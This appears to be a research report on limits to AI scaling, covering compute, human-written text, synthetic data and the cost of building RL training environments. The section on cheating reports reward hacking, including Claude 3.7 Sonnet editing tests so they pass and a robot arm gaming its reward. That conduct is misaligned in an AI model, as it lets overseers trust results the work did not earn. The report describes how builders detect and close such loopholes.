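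The study's compute forecast has held up reasonably well so far. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 400 times the size of Grok 4's, and fourfold annual growth from 2025 would reach that size in late 2029. If algorithmic efficiency also kept tripling each year, such a run in 2030 would be equivalent to about 10³⁴ FLOP in Cotra's terms, roughly 100 times her short-horizon estimate and a little under half of her medium-horizon one.

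Epoch AI's later work mostly ranks the constraints in the same order. In April 2025 it projected that the leading AI supercomputer of mid-2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and 9 gigawatts of power. Developers could probably find the chips and the money, but perhaps not the power, according to PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* again found that growth could continue to 2030. Its most credible reasons for a change of course were a shortage of chips or energy, a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, and the automation of research, but not a shortage of data. The 2026 essay on the labs' share of compute puts more weight on money, at least for the years after the labs are using most of the world's chips.

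### Does more compute still make better models?

OpenAI used to train each generation of GPT with about 100 times the compute of the last. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5's pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP if it had followed this pattern. Instead, GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, and many people concluded that scaling had stopped working.

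Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) offers a different explanation. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to scale up post-training, the stage after pretraining, which includes RL. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less because post-training was still small. As a rough illustration, a lab that might previously have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model, GPT-5, which beat GPT-4.5 at many useful tasks.

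So the return on one use of compute had fallen below the return on another, which doesn't mean that compute in general adds little. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute, including experiments and final training runs, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, or keep post-training the smaller model until it had used as much compute. Epoch AI thinks this was because the company had scaled post-training as far as it could in the time available. Going further would have taken post-training data that OpenAI didn't have, or more experiments than it had the time or chips to run. It was also under pressure from competitors to release something. Epoch AI is reconstructing this from outside the company, and its account doesn't settle which shortage mattered most. But this is one of the few cases where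 a lack of data may have helped determine the size of a leading model.

Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop in training compute and probably to use more than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but the prediction is hard to check. In May 2026, Epoch AI noted that it had limited data on the training compute of closed models after early 2025. A smaller run would also not necessarily mean that compute or data was scarce. For instance, OpenAI paused some of its RL training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 for safety reasons.

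Post-training compute could grow unusually fast in 2024 and 2025 because it started from almost nothing. By one estimate that Epoch AI cites, labs could increase it tenfold every four months. That took little extra compute while post-training made up 1% of the total, but it becomes impossible once post-training makes up half. Reflection's Beam model had already reached this point by 2026, with an RL run that used more chips than pretraining did, for about as long. To keep scaling from there, a lab must buy much more compute overall and have enough text and tasks to use it on.

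## Is the supply of human-written text running out?

Pretraining compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the text on the web has been growing by only about 3% a year, according to figures that Kim and colleagues cite. At the Chinchilla ratio, four times the compute requires about twice the text. If both trends continue, developers will eventually have too little new text to use all their compute.

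### How much text is there?

In the best-known estimate, *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022) compared the stock of public text written by people with the growth of training sets. They redid the calculation in 2024. They measured the public web by Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. With about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token, these central estimates give about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each figure, they got a median of 510 trillion tokens and a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Most of that spread comes from the number of pages, which could be anywhere from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

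Much of this text isn't worth training on. In 2023, Marion and colleagues got their best results after discarding 90% of a web dataset, while others did well with lighter filtering. Villalobos and colleagues concluded that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text after removing duplicates. Because a model can train on the same text several times, they then multiplied what was left by up to five. In their 2024 summary, they estimated the resulting effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

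In 2024 the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing 2.4-fold a year. Villalobos and colleagues averaged two projections of training set size. One continued this trend, and the other calculated how much text would be needed to train at the Chinchilla ratio with future compute. Their median estimate is that a single training run will use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032.

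Even large errors in the estimated stock would not move these dates much. When demand grows 2.4-fold a year, doubling the stock delays exhaustion by less than ten months. Adding all the text on social media and in messaging apps would delay it by about a year and a half. Paying people to write more would not help much either. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

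In 2022, researchers expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate of the supply fivefold, after learning that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and scientific papers. Evidence that models can train on the same text more than once raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five.

The forecast also depends on how developers divide their compute between model size and training text. Smaller models are cheaper to run, so a company with many customers may train one on more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) notes that developers rarely train deployed models at that ratio. If they used five times as many tokens per parameter, the stock of text would run out in 2027. At 100 times, it would have run out in 2025.

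Published figures suggest that the supply hasn't run out. Reflection's Beam, a 2026 model, processed 23.8 trillion tokens, or about 8% of the effective stock, even though it used roughly 50 times as many tokens per active parameter as the Chinchilla ratio calls for. Beam is much smaller than the leading models, whose developers seldom say how much text they used. As a rough estimate, xAI's Grok 4 would have processed about 41 trillion tokens, or 14% of the stock, if all of its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP had gone into pretraining at the Chinchilla ratio. The true figure is higher if xAI trained a smaller model for longer, and lower to the extent that it used the compute for RL.

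### What is a second pass worth?

A model learns less from a passage the second time, because it has already learned part of what is there. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured how much less. They trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, and fitted a formula in which each pass is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the passes gives the effective data, D′, which is the amount of fresh text that would have been equally useful:

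D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one fewer than the number of passes. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeated text loses value. The best fit was R* = 15.39, which makes each pass worth about 6% less than the last.

Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens. In billions, four passes (three repeats) are worth

100 + 100 × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) ≈ 373

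and 40 passes (39 repeats) are worth

100 + 100 × 15.39 × (1 − e^(−39/15.39)) ≈ 1,517

| Passes over 100 billion tokens | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 billion | 100 billion |
| 4 | 400 billion | 373 billion |
| 16 | 1.6 trillion | 1.06 trillion |
| 40 | 4 trillion | 1.52 trillion |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.64 trillion |

Repeating the same text a few times in training works nearly as well as using new text. In one of the largest experiments, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained on 178 billion tokens once. But the benefit shrinks with more repeats, and a fortieth pass through 100 billion tokens helps only about as much as training on 8 billion new ones.

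The formula assumes that repetition can stop helping but can never do harm. In fact it can make a model worse, and Muennighoff and colleagues left such runs out when they fitted the constants. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count repeated tokens at full value but add a penalty for memorising them. In the simplest version, the penalty is

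P × R × N / U

where P is a constant and N the number of parameters. Large models with little text therefore suffer most from repetition.

Based on their formula, Muennighoff and colleagues recommend putting extra compute mainly into more passes over the data, while Lovelace and colleagues' formula leads them to recommend a larger model and fewer passes once compute is plentiful. Lovelace's team tested both formulas with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The older formula gave a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven passes, and theirs gave one with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three. Their model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, compared with 19.3 for the other.

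The figure for 40 passes is therefore probably too optimistic for a large model trained with an ordinary recipe. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, also find that the best number of passes changes with model size. When they mixed a small specialist collection into general text, a model with 520 million parameters did better with eight passes over the collection than with sixteen. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) finds that uneven repetition can waste compute even when repeats make up only a tenth of the training tokens, though its largest model had just 344 million parameters.

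### Can compute make up for missing text?

Developers can reduce the harm from repetition with regularisation, which means adding penalties or noise that make it harder for a model to memorise its training text. Lovelace and colleagues made the standard penalty on large parameter values ten times stronger, which cut the harm from repetition by about 70%.

The fivefold saving in text that Kim and colleagues estimated for their best recipe assumes unlimited compute. Among the models they actually trained, a single well-regularised model matched what the standard recipe would achieve with about twice the text, and averaging the predictions of five such models raised this to 3.75 times. Running several models at once takes a lot of compute, so they also trained one small model on text generated by averaging the predictions of eight models, and it kept 83% of the improvement.

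Kim and colleagues got their most striking result in mathematics. They trained eight versions of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model further on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text and averaged them. The combination scored 40.6% across three mathematics tests, while a model trained on 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. They count this as a 17.5-fold saving in data. But they had improved the training settings only for the small dataset, where using smaller batches alone had raised the score from 30.6% to 34.5%. Improving the settings for the large dataset too would probably make the saving smaller.

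Diffusion language models learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens in a passage, using the words on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so repeating a passage gives the model a new task. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 200 models on between 25 million and 100 million unique tokens. They estimated R* at about 500 for diffusion models and found that repeated text remained nearly as good as fresh text for up to 100 passes.

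Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran larger experiments in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. Their diffusion model with a billion parameters learned about as much from 500 million unique tokens as an ordinary model did from 1.5 billion. They also trained a diffusion coding model and an ordinary one on roughly 150 passes through 10 billion tokens of Python, and the diffusion model overtook the ordinary one. When text is plentiful, however, diffusion models can need up to 16 times as much compute to match ordinary models.

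Much of diffusion models' advantage may come from comparing them with poorly tuned ordinary models. Both teams gave their ordinary models the standard penalty on large parameters, which is too weak for heavily repeated text. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), Xu, Wu and colleagues first reproduced the result on 100 million tokens, where an ordinary model had a loss of 3.88 and a diffusion model had a loss of 3.60. With a much stronger penalty, the losses fell to 3.42 and 3.48. That is roughly a tie, because the method of measuring a diffusion model's loss can overstate it. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the gain mainly to randomly hiding tokens during training, which also works for ordinary models.

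Ni and colleagues had tried adding noise to ordinary models, though not with such a strong penalty, and found that it narrowed the gap without closing it. When Xu and colleagues trained well-regularised ordinary models on partly hidden text as well as the original, the models improved as much as they would have with 1.3 times the text. This gain is far smaller than the threefold saving that Ni and colleagues reported. The various methods all work partly by preventing memorisation, so a developer can't simply multiply their savings together.

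### Text rewritten by AI

AI systems can easily produce enough text. According to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. It is harder to produce text from which a new model can learn something it couldn't learn from the original text.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, started with 164,000 web documents and had a Llama model rewrite each one as up to 32 encyclopaedia articles. They trained a new model on the originals and rewrites together and tested it on ordinary web text. It did as well as it would have with 1.48 times as much real text, but further rewriting seemed unlikely to help much. They then split each document into pieces and inserted an AI-written explanation of how each piece leads to the next. This raised the figure to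 1.80 times, with less sign of levelling off.

The experiment doesn't show that a developer could get this much from its own text alone. The rewriting model had 8 billion parameters and came from a family that Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so it could have added knowledge that the 164,000 documents lacked. The researchers expect the method to work without outside help at a larger scale. Their 2025 experiments offer some support. A model trained on real text mixed with a second model's output did better than the second model, even though both were the same size and had learned from the same real text.

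### How far can these results be extrapolated?

| Method | Models tested | Unique text | Estimated saving in text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger regularisation (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | 1.4 billion parameters | 200 million tokens | 2.1 times |
| Regularisation and averaging (Kim and colleagues, 2025) | Five of 1.4 billion | 200 million tokens | 3.75 times |
| Diffusion, against weakly regularised models (Ni and colleagues) | 1 billion | 500 million tokens | 3 times |
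| Partly hidden text, on top of strong regularisation (Xu and colleagues) | Up to 1.4 billion | 200–400 million tokens | 1.3 times |
| AI-rewritten text (Kim and colleagues, 2026) | 300 million | 200 million tokens | 1.5 to 1.8 times |

Beam's developers had 13.7 trillion unique tokens, almost 70,000 times as many as most of these experiments used. Kim and colleagues repeated their 2025 experiment with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar saving, which is some reason to expect it to hold with more text. But an eightfold range is weak evidence about what happens with thousands of times more text, and they describe their estimates of the trend as noisy.

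Even if the savings carry over, the compute might not be available. The five models that achieved the 3.75-fold saving took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, roughly 10,000 times the compute implied by the Chinchilla ratio for 200 million tokens. Scaling the same proportions up to 10 trillion unique tokens would take more than 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which exceeds the largest run that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030. A single model with half the saving would need about a tenth as much compute, which is still nearly 70 times what Grok 4 took.

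Compute can replace a good deal of text, but this takes more compute than labs could afford in 2026. If a cheaper method is found, the full fivefold saving in text would cover just under two years of growth in demand.

### Does AI-written text ruin the models trained on it?

In 2023 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues coined the term "model collapse" for what happens when models train on other models' output. In the basic set-up, each model trains only on text from the model before it. According to Villalobos and colleagues' summary of the finding, the output becomes more uniform and less realistic over several generations.

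In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues changed one feature of the set-up by keeping the original human data and adding each generation's output to it. The models then stopped getting worse after a few generations.

A simple statistical model explains the difference. Any finite sample contains random errors, and a model trained on it reproduces some of them. If each generation replaces the data, the old errors remain and each generation adds new ones of the same size, so after ten generations the error is ten times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the second batch is half the total and adds a quarter as much error, the third adds a ninth, and so on. After ten generations the error is 1.55 times the original, and it never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) is named after this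 limit.

*Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) points out that human text still makes up a shrinking share of the total when data accumulate. Developers therefore don't need to keep that share above some minimum to avoid collapse. However, *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulation works for sufficiently well-behaved models but fails badly for some others.

Developers keep their old collections of web pages, so accumulation is closer to what they do. Collapse is therefore a poor reason to expect AI progress to stop. But in the simple model, AI-written text still leaves the error above its starting point, so adding it without selection doesn't make up for a shortage of human text. Developers need to improve on the raw output, for example by averaging several models or, in mathematics and programming, by checking the answers.

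### Text that developers can't use

Some existing text is off limits to AI developers. Website owners can block the crawlers that collect pages, and publishers can sue over copying or demand payment for a licence. Villalobos and colleagues adjust their estimate of the stock of text for quality and repetition, but not for these restrictions.

The share of text lost to restrictions is uncertain, but it would have to be very large to change the overall dates. If restrictions removed half of the usable stock, it would run out less than ten months sooner. If they removed 90%, it would run out about two years and eight months sooner. Blocking a crawler today also doesn't remove copies that have already been made, although a lawsuit can still target them. Developers hold their own copies, and the public archive Common Crawl has collected more than 250 billion pages.

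Restrictions on crawling could reduce the quality of the available text more than the quantity. Publishers of carefully edited text, such as newspapers and scientific journals, have the most to sell, so they have the strongest reason to block crawlers. Losing a specialist journal barely reduces the number of tokens available, but a developer may have no substitute for its contents.

Private text is plentiful but even harder to get. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens. Training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy, and rival companies own the platforms, so no single developer is likely to get all of it. The text is probably also lower in quality than ordinary web pages.

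### Has the text limit stopped larger pretraining runs from helping?

Reflection has run short of human-written text in some subjects. But Beam trained on its code 2.3 times, which by Muennighoff's formula was worth about as much as training once on 2.25 times as much distinct code, so repetition lost only about 2% of the benefit. GPT-5's smaller training run is not good evidence of a text shortage either, because post-training had become a cheaper way to improve models.

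Villalobos and colleagues expect a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 100 times the size of Grok 4's, to exhaust the stock of human-written text. If training compute grew fourfold a year from 2025, developers would reach that size in late 2028, or about six months later if half of the compute went to reinforcement learning instead.

Training bigger models on the same text would still help after that, but less and less. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it could improve models as much as another hundredfold increase in compute would with enough text to match. This may be optimistic, because the estimate relies on the Chinchilla formula, in which a shortage of text harms a large model's performance no more than a small one's. Xu and colleagues found that the harm grows with model size.

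As of late 2026, the limited supply of human-written text has slightly reduced the gains from larger pretraining runs, mainly in subjects where good text is scarce, but it has not eliminated them.

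## What limits the supply of training environments?

Unlike web text, most reinforcement learning tasks don't exist until developers build them, which can take a lot of labour, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a market report by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The supply therefore depends on how fast people can build good environments and how soon models become too capable to learn much from them.

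### How an environment gets built

Suppose a lab wants its model to do an analyst's spreadsheet work. It commissions a copy of a spreadsheet program and tasks for the model to do in it, such as turning a raw list of sales into a table of revenue by region.

Engineers build the setting first. They often copy software instead of using the real thing because many live websites unpredictably block automated visitors or ask for proof that the visitor is human. But the copy has to behave like the original. One lab researcher complained to Barber and Denain that vendors use AI to write buggy imitations of websites that are useless for training.

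The copy also has to respond quickly, recover from crashes, and stop the model from escaping or using up the machine's memory, as Patel and AJ (2025) explain in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*. Most environments run on ordinary servers, separate from the AI chips, so a slow environment can leave expensive chips idle. A lab also needs to run many copies at once. The developer of the Kimi models can run more than 10,000.

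Next, someone who knows the work writes the tasks. A copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks. Coding environments more often have one each, because setting up another environment takes little work. According to Kourabi and Patel, software engineers build the environment, but finance professionals, doctors or lawyers often design the tasks for their own fields, write the expected solutions and specify what should earn a reward.

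The grader for the sales task can compare the model's table with a reference table. It should accept a correct table whose columns are in a different order, and reject one that has the right total but puts some sales in the wrong region. When a task has no single right answer, experts write a rubric, a list of criteria for a second model to apply. OpenAI gathered more than 260 physicians to write rubrics for one set of healthcare tasks.

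Even when a computer can measure everything that matters, someone has to decide how much each measure should count. Google trained a model called AlphaChip to lay out computer chips, and scored its layouts on wire length, congestion and density. Patel and AJ note that the engineers needed extensive experiments to decide how much weight to give each measure.

A second expert then tries to solve the task blind, without having seen the intended solution. If this expert fails, the instructions may leave something out, or the grader may be rejecting correct answers. Blind solving gets expensive as tasks get longer. At an assumed wage of $100 an hour, it costs $400 for a four-hour task and $8,000 for a two-week one.

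Many candidate tasks fail these checks. SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, started with 450,000 proposed changes to public software projects and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than one in twenty. Software did the filtering, so each rejection cost little, but rejecting a task that an expert wrote by hand wastes hours of paid work.

### Which tasks can a model still learn from?

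Before using a task, the lab or vendor has the current model attempt it many times to measure its pass rate. The pass rate affects how strongly training reinforces each success. In a simplified calculation, each attempt scores 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, and the training algorithm subtracts the group's average score. If 16 of 64 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The algorithm then makes what the model did in the successful attempts more likely.

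If all 64 rollouts pass, the average is 1 and every rollout gets 1 − 1 = 0. If all fail, every rollout gets 0 − 0 = 0. Either way, the model learns nothing from the 64 attempts the lab paid for.

Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted the model to pass a new task at least 2% or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 rollouts. These standards are related. If each attempt has the same chance p of passing, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

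1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a pass rate of 2%, the chance of at least one success is about 73% in 64 independent attempts (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) and about 92% in 128 (1 − 0.98¹²⁸).

| Pass rate | At least one success in 64 attempts | At least one success in 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 27% | 47% |
| 1% | 47% | 72% |
| 2% | 73% | 92% |
| 5% | 96% | 99.9% |

A builder who gives the model 64 attempts at each task and discards the tasks it never solves will lose about a quarter of those with a 2% pass rate, even though the model could have learned from them. Running 128 attempts reduces the loss to 8% but doubles the compute. A blind solve also helps, because if a person has managed the task, the builder knows it is possible and can keep it for a stronger model.

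One interviewee suggested mixing tasks that the model passes 0%, 5% and 30% of the time. As the model learns from the easier tasks, it starts to pass some of those it always failed. Labs might discard a task once the pass rate reaches around 70%, because the model has less left to gain from it and the lab can use the same chips on something harder. The model can still learn from the task, since its results vary as much at 70% as at 30%.

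The small number of questions used in RL can make it look less demanding than it is. Alibaba's Qwen team used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers in one stage of training, but the questions had to be new to the model, cover many subjects, and be as hard as possible without being out of reach. Patel and AJ point out that finding such questions takes extensive filtering and many runs of the model.

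A task that is unsuitable for RL may still be useful for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples, so one good solution is enough. According to Barber and Denain, supervised fine-tuning is more practical when good solutions are easy to produce but a reliable grader is not.

### How quickly do environments wear out?

Jerry Wu, the chief executive of Halluminate, a start-up that builds environments for financial work, estimates that the complexity of such environments must roughly double every six to eight months to keep up with better models (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). At that rate, complexity grows by a factor of about 2.8 to 4 each year. If the labour needed to build a task grew as fast, a vendor would have to increase its labour by the same factor each year just to supply the same number of useful tasks.

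The true figure may be lower. Wu sells environments, so he has a reason to stress how quickly old ones become obsolete. Part of the extra complexity also comes from adding files, many of which AI can probably produce cheaply.

Copies of software stay useful for longer than the tasks set in them. Kourabi and Patel describe website copies as one-time purchases that labs reuse for later models, and labs also use records of old attempts in other stages of training. A lab that already has a good copy of a spreadsheet program mainly has to pay for harder tasks to set in it.

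So far, vendors have not run out of harder tasks. In August 2026 Halluminate tested seven leading models on 88 tasks that practising deal professionals had written and reviewed, based on anonymised private-equity deals. The best model's average score was 51%. One task was to revise a contract document using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The terms changed along the way, so the model had to work out which instructions were still current.

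### Why is cheating so hard to prevent?

The people Barber and Denain interviewed named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment. A model asked to fix a bug might search for a published solution or find the fix in a later version of the code. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made tests pass by editing them instead of repairing the code.

Designers often don't notice a loophole in a grader until a model has used it. In an older robotics experiment, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the block. Reading the grader's code beforehand can therefore catch only the loopholes that somebody thinks of.

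Builders have to let a model attempt the task, read the attempts that scored well, close any loopholes and try again. One founder said this takes "many many iterations". A repair can also make the grader reject legitimate solutions, so builders have to check for that each time.

Cheating does more damage on hard tasks because it accounts for a larger share of the rewarded attempts. Suppose a model cheats its way to a pass in 1% of its attempts. If it also passes honestly in 50% of them, about one in fifty rewarded attempts is a cheat. If it passes honestly in only 2%, the share rises to one in three. The difficult tasks that leading models need therefore require much more reliable graders than easy ones do.

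Anthropic substantially reduced reward hacking in its Claude 4 models by improving its environments, clarifying the reward signals and monitoring the models, according to Patel and AJ. By early 2026 models in general had become less prone to reward hacking, but Barber and Denain found that preventing it was still a top priority.

### What do environments cost?

Most of the public information on prices comes from Barber and Denain, who spoke to nine people, received written answers from nine others, and published the results in early 2026. The price of a simple website copy comes from SemiAnalysis.

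| Purchase | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | $200 to $2,000, and in rare cases $20,000 |
| Contract with one vendor, per quarter | Often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

The cost of the software matters less when it supports many tasks. A $300,000 copy of Slack adds $3,000 to the cost of each task if the lab uses it for 100 tasks, but only $600 if it uses it for 500. Simple websites barely affect a large lab's budget. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them. Each hundred would cost about $2 million.

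Exclusive contracts make progress more expensive for the whole industry. If five labs each insist on exclusive rights, vendors have to build five environments, each with its own experts and quality control, instead of building one and selling it to all five. The premium of four to five times for exclusivity is roughly what a vendor would need to make up for losing the other customers.

Reflection used nearly one million tasks to train Beam, which would have cost $200 million to $2 billion at $200 to $2,000 each. Labs can't be buying all their tasks at these prices, and they also use automated methods, which can turn existing code into tasks much more cheaply. The expensive tasks are the ones that need an expert's time.

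### Can vendors make more without making them worse?

The founders and researchers in the interviews said that the difficulty is managing experts and checking their work, and that finding them is not especially hard. For example, contractors may secretly have a language model write their tasks, and someone has to notice. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of making more tasks at the required quality kept the company from earning more.

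Good supervisors are scarcer than good experts because few people both understand the subject and know which tasks are hard for the latest models. The interviewees suggested people who use AI coding tools heavily or have created benchmarks that researchers use. An experienced accountant may have neither background.

Still, the industry has expanded quickly. In January 2026 Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling environments, nearly all with fewer than 20 employees and one to three customers. Investors have since put much more money into these companies. Bespoke Labs, for instance, raised $40 million in July (Dina 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

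Older data companies have also moved into the market. Scale AI, which used to supply mainly human-labelled data, wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments. Mercor, which connects labs with experts, agreed in the summer to buy the environment company Deeptune. Mercor's gross revenue reached $2 billion a year in June, double the level a few months earlier, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Explores Stake in AI Data Provider Mercor At $20B Valuation*. That figure includes other kinds of expert data, so spending on environments alone is smaller.

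Halluminate has nine employees, and Shao reports that its annualized revenue is in the mid-eight figures, or very roughly $50 million. That would be more than $5 million per employee, though this figure exaggerates how much each employee produces because outside experts do some of the work. But the company is profitable, and four of the five leading American labs with closed models pay for its environments. We would expect a small firm to have high earnings if good environments were scarce, but those earnings should also attract competitors.

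Labs are trying to bring down the price of environments. Anthropic works with more than a dozen vendors and is often a new vendor's first customer. Kourabi and Patel think it wants to turn environments into a commodity. They believe OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and they report that it is building its own team to avoid paying vendors' margins. Making environments internally also keeps a lab's training priorities secret, and when the environments cover AI research, the lab's own staff are the experts.

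Software companies have an advantage in building training environments because they already own the products that others have to copy. Google has Docs and Sheets, and it knows how hundreds of millions of people use them. Some companies have partnered with labs, as Benchling, which makes software for biologists, has with Anthropic. Others refuse to cooperate, including Amazon, which blocks most AI agents from its website and has sued the AI search company Perplexity over its shopping tool. A lab can still build an imitation of Amazon's site, but it can't see how customers behave on the real one.

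### How much should a lab spend on one task?

A bad task wastes the compute a lab uses to train on it. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) use this to estimate how much labs should pay for tasks. They work at Mechanize, a start-up that sells environments, so they benefit if labs accept their argument.

They started with the price of xAI's Grok 4, which was $15 per million output tokens. They used this price to value the compute, since xAI could have sold that compute to customers instead. In their experience, an attempt at one of the most advanced RL tasks used about 100,000 tokens in mid-2025. Transcripts were getting about five times longer each year, so they expected attempts to reach 500,000 tokens within a year.

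500,000 tokens × $15 per million = $7.50 a rollout

$7.50 × 64 rollouts = $480 for each training run

$480 × 5 runs = $2,400 over the life of the task

With the shorter attempts of 2025, the same calculation gives $480 over the life of the task. Erdil and colleagues concluded that spending much less than about $500 on a task was already inefficient, and predicted that labs would pay a few thousand dollars within a year. About halfway through that year, the prices in Barber and Denain's interviews were mostly lower but had reached the same order of magnitude.

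A commenter on a post by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, gave a much lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 in compute for a hard software-engineering task. This assumes 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to $1 each. Mechanize's total of 320 rollouts (64 in each of five runs) falls within that range, but its cost per rollout is 7.5 to 75 times higher.

Part of the difference comes from the price of compute. The commenter argued that customers may pay three times what the compute costs the lab. The customer price is a fair measure of what a lab gives up if it is turning customers away for lack of chips, but the cost of running the chips is more relevant if it has some to spare. The commenter also expected labs to train on many smaller tasks with shorter attempts. Another participant replied that hard software tasks often take millions of tokens, which would make Mechanize's assumption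 too low for them.

Beam's RL run provides a rough check on the compute cost per task. It took about 7 million chip-hours for over 100 million rollouts, or about four minutes of chip time per rollout. Assuming a chip-hour costs $3, that is about 21 cents per rollout, or $21 for a task with 100 rollouts.

| Estimate | Compute per rollout | Rollouts per task | Compute per task | One tenth of that |
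|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanize, attempts of mid-2025 | $1.50 | 320 | $480 | $48 |
| Mechanize, forecast for 2026 | $7.50 | 320 | $2,400 | $240 |
| Commenter, low end | $0.10 | 100 | $10 | $1 |
| Commenter, high end | $1 | 1,000 | $1,000 | $100 |
| Beam, at $3 a chip-hour | $0.21 | 100 | $21 | $2 |

The Beam figure supports the lower estimate for an average task. But Beam is a fairly small model trained on a broad mixture of tasks, so its figure is weaker evidence of what a leading lab spends on its hardest tasks. Both estimates could be right, but for different tasks.

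The last column matters because it isn't obvious that a lab should spend as much on a task as on the compute used with it. Erdil and colleagues argue that data and compute are complements, so neglecting either wastes money spent on the other. That is a good reason not to use $2,400 of compute on a poor $100 task, but it doesn't establish the best ratio of task spending to compute spending. If a $200 task is nearly as good as a $2,000 one, the lab should buy the cheaper one however much compute it plans to use.

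Paying experts to check tasks makes more sense as attempts get longer and use more compute. Suppose one task in five is broken. If a lab spends $2,400 on compute per task, it wastes an average of $480 per task, so it could justify spending up to that much per task on checks that catch every broken one. With Beam's $21 of compute per task, the same checks would be worth about $4 per task, which is too little to pay a human expert. If broken tasks also teach the model to cheat, checks are worth more in both cases.

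### What do the budgets show?

Barber and Denain compare Anthropic's reported $1 billion plan for environments with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2026. The figures are for different companies, and Anthropic's is only a plan.

Tom's Hardware estimates from Anthropic's accounts that the company used at least $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal purposes in the first half of 2026. A plan to spend $1 billion a year on tasks comes to $500 million over six months, or about a twelfth as much. If half of that compute went to RL, a share Anthropic doesn't disclose, matching it dollar for dollar would mean spending about $3 billion on tasks in six months, and spending a tenth as much would mean about $300 million. The planned $500 million is much closer to the lower figure.

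Actual purchases may have been smaller still. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments from vendors, under contracts signed in 2025, and expects that spending to grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even if Anthropic was spending $90 million, fivefold growth would bring the total to only $450 million. Wing has invested in Bespoke Labs, so it has little reason to understate the market, but its estimate excludes what Anthropic spends on building environments in-house.

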